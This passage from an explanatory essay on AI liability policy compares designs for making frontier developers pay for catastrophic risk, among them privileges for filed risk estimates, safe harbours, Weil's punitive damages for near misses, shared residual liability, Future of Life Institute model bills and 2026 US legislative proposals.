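A legislature could make filed estimates privileged, so that plaintiffs couldn't use them in court. This would protect developers who filed honest high estimates, but also those who filed dishonest low ones. A narrower privilege would work better. Neither side could use the filed estimate to set the award, but plaintiffs could use it to prove that the developer had lied. The jury would estimate N from the test results and other evidence, so a developer could no longer cut the award to a tenth by filing a tenth of the true risk.

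Safe harbours, which protect companies that meet set conditions, can reward disclosure without rewarding accuracy. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit developers' liability for critical harms if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported it, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer could meet the publication condition as easily with a falsely low risk estimate as with an honest one, though it might lose the protection if the falsehood were provably reckless.

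*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting participating developers from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. In one version, this protection is only a presumption in the developer's favour, which a plaintiff could overcome with evidence. A law could specify that proof that the developer had seriously understated a risk would be enough to overcome it. Developers would then need to report risks honestly to keep the protection when they were sued.

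If courts charged only for understatement, an honest developer would pay nothing for the risk it created. The government could therefore collect a yearly fee equal to the declared expected loss, and courts could charge for any understatement after a near miss. In the running example, an honest developer pays $5 billion a year. Declaring a risk of 0.001% reduces the fee to $0.5 billion but leads to a $90 billion award if a near miss happens, which adds an expected $4.5 billion a year. The total is the same, so the award must be larger to make honesty cheaper. Doubling it raises the expected cost of lying to $9.5 billion a year. But a developer that can pay an award of at most $50 billion would expect lying to cost only $3 billion a year.

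### Preventing near misses, or hiding them

The more a developer must pay for a near miss, the more it gains by making near misses rarer without making catastrophes rarer. If there were no limit on what it could pay, doing this wouldn't reduce its expected punitive damages, because the award rises as near misses become less likely. But if it can pay at most $50 billion, cutting the yearly chance of a near miss from 5% to 1% saves it $2 billion a year on average and leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. Weil acknowledges this danger in a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of the proposal, and would rely on the elasticity terms to counter it.

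If a $100 billion award would already take everything a developer has, a further fine would not deter it from hiding the near miss, so executives would have to face criminal penalties. A discount for prompt disclosure has the same drawback as the one for posted bonds, because cutting the award to $25 billion would also cut the developer's expected yearly cost from $5 billion to $1.25 billion.

Many near misses would never reach court even if everyone were honest. If a thief steals a model's weights but hasn't yet hurt anyone, there is no injured person who can sue for damages, however dangerous the theft was.

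### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, sets out the Lawfare proposal to make other frontier developers pay the damages that the responsible developer can't. The proposal is based on the state guaranty funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, approximated from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

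Suppose a disaster does $150 billion of damage and the responsible developer can pay only $50 billion. If four rivals split the rest equally, each owes $25 billion. At a 1% yearly chance of such a disaster, each rival would pay an average of $250 million a year for someone else's risk. It would therefore gain from spending less than $125 million a year to halve that risk. Friedman expects companies to share safety tools and agree on audits, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary.

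Spreading the cost could make the developer responsible less careful, so Friedman's simplest safeguard is to charge rivals only after that developer has run out of money. Charging them sooner might save a developer that was doing valuable safety work, and it could repay its rivals over time.

Before a release, rivals would have both a reason and the expertise to challenge a developer's low risk figure. After a disaster, though, they would all gain from a low damage award. If they also shared the cost of Weil's punitive damages, they would have a reason to help hide near misses. The suggested riskiness formula doesn't use the risks companies report, so it gives them no new reason to understate those risks. But it mostly measures size, so a careful company could pay as much as a careless one.

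Weil estimates that pooling companies' resources through joint liability raises the largest harm they can pay for by less than a factor of ten.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for US states. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers of frontier models strictly liable once a model causes any of the following within twelve months:

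- 100 deaths
- 500 serious injuries or illnesses
- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The bill covers general-purpose models from developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be jointly liable, but uninvolved rivals would owe nothing. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Business customers and users would be exempt, and a developer couldn't use contracts to pass its liability on to them.

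The institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is kept inside laboratories. Its bill wouldn't require them to prove it, so a developer's filed risk estimate would have much less effect on whether the developer had to compensate them. Developers would have one less reason to avoid writing estimates down, but no added reward for making them accurate. A separate model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat frontier models as products and list factors for deciding whether one is defective. Internal documents would probably matter more under that test than under the first bill.

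Weil's clinical trial, which injures a few hundred people, would probably fall below the catastrophe threshold. Victims could still sue under ordinary law, but the bill does not charge developers for harm that might have happened.

| Design | What makes developers pay | Insurance | Disclosure of risk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's punitive damages | A smaller harm that reveals an uninsurable risk | Compulsory, rising with a model's dangerous abilities | From insurers, under Weil's 2026 proposal |
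| Shared residual liability | A catastrophe the responsible developer can't fully pay for | None required, though companies might form mutuals | None required |
| The institute's strict liability bill | Harm above the catastrophe threshold | None required | None required |

Weil was still presenting strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages as one package in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026). Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability, because companies have little to insure against if nobody can make them pay. The institute's bill imposes liability without requiring insurance, which leaves the judgment-proof problem unsolved.

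### Bills in 2026

Lawmakers proposed many changes to AI liability in 2026, but none seems to make developers pay for a catastrophe that didn't happen. A Michigan bill on chatbots that could harm children does include punitive damages, according to Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*.

In Congress, the AI LEAD Act gained cosponsors in March. It would let people sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises or dangerous products, according to PolicyRisk. Senator Josh Hawley called for new rules at a hearing on 30 September, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports. The next day, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally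 liable for hacking incidents. The following week, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Other federal proposals could block a state law like the institute's. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks, but would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A federal duty of care would probably keep lawsuits focused on whether a developer had behaved reasonably, the issue on which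 its own risk estimates are most likely to become evidence.
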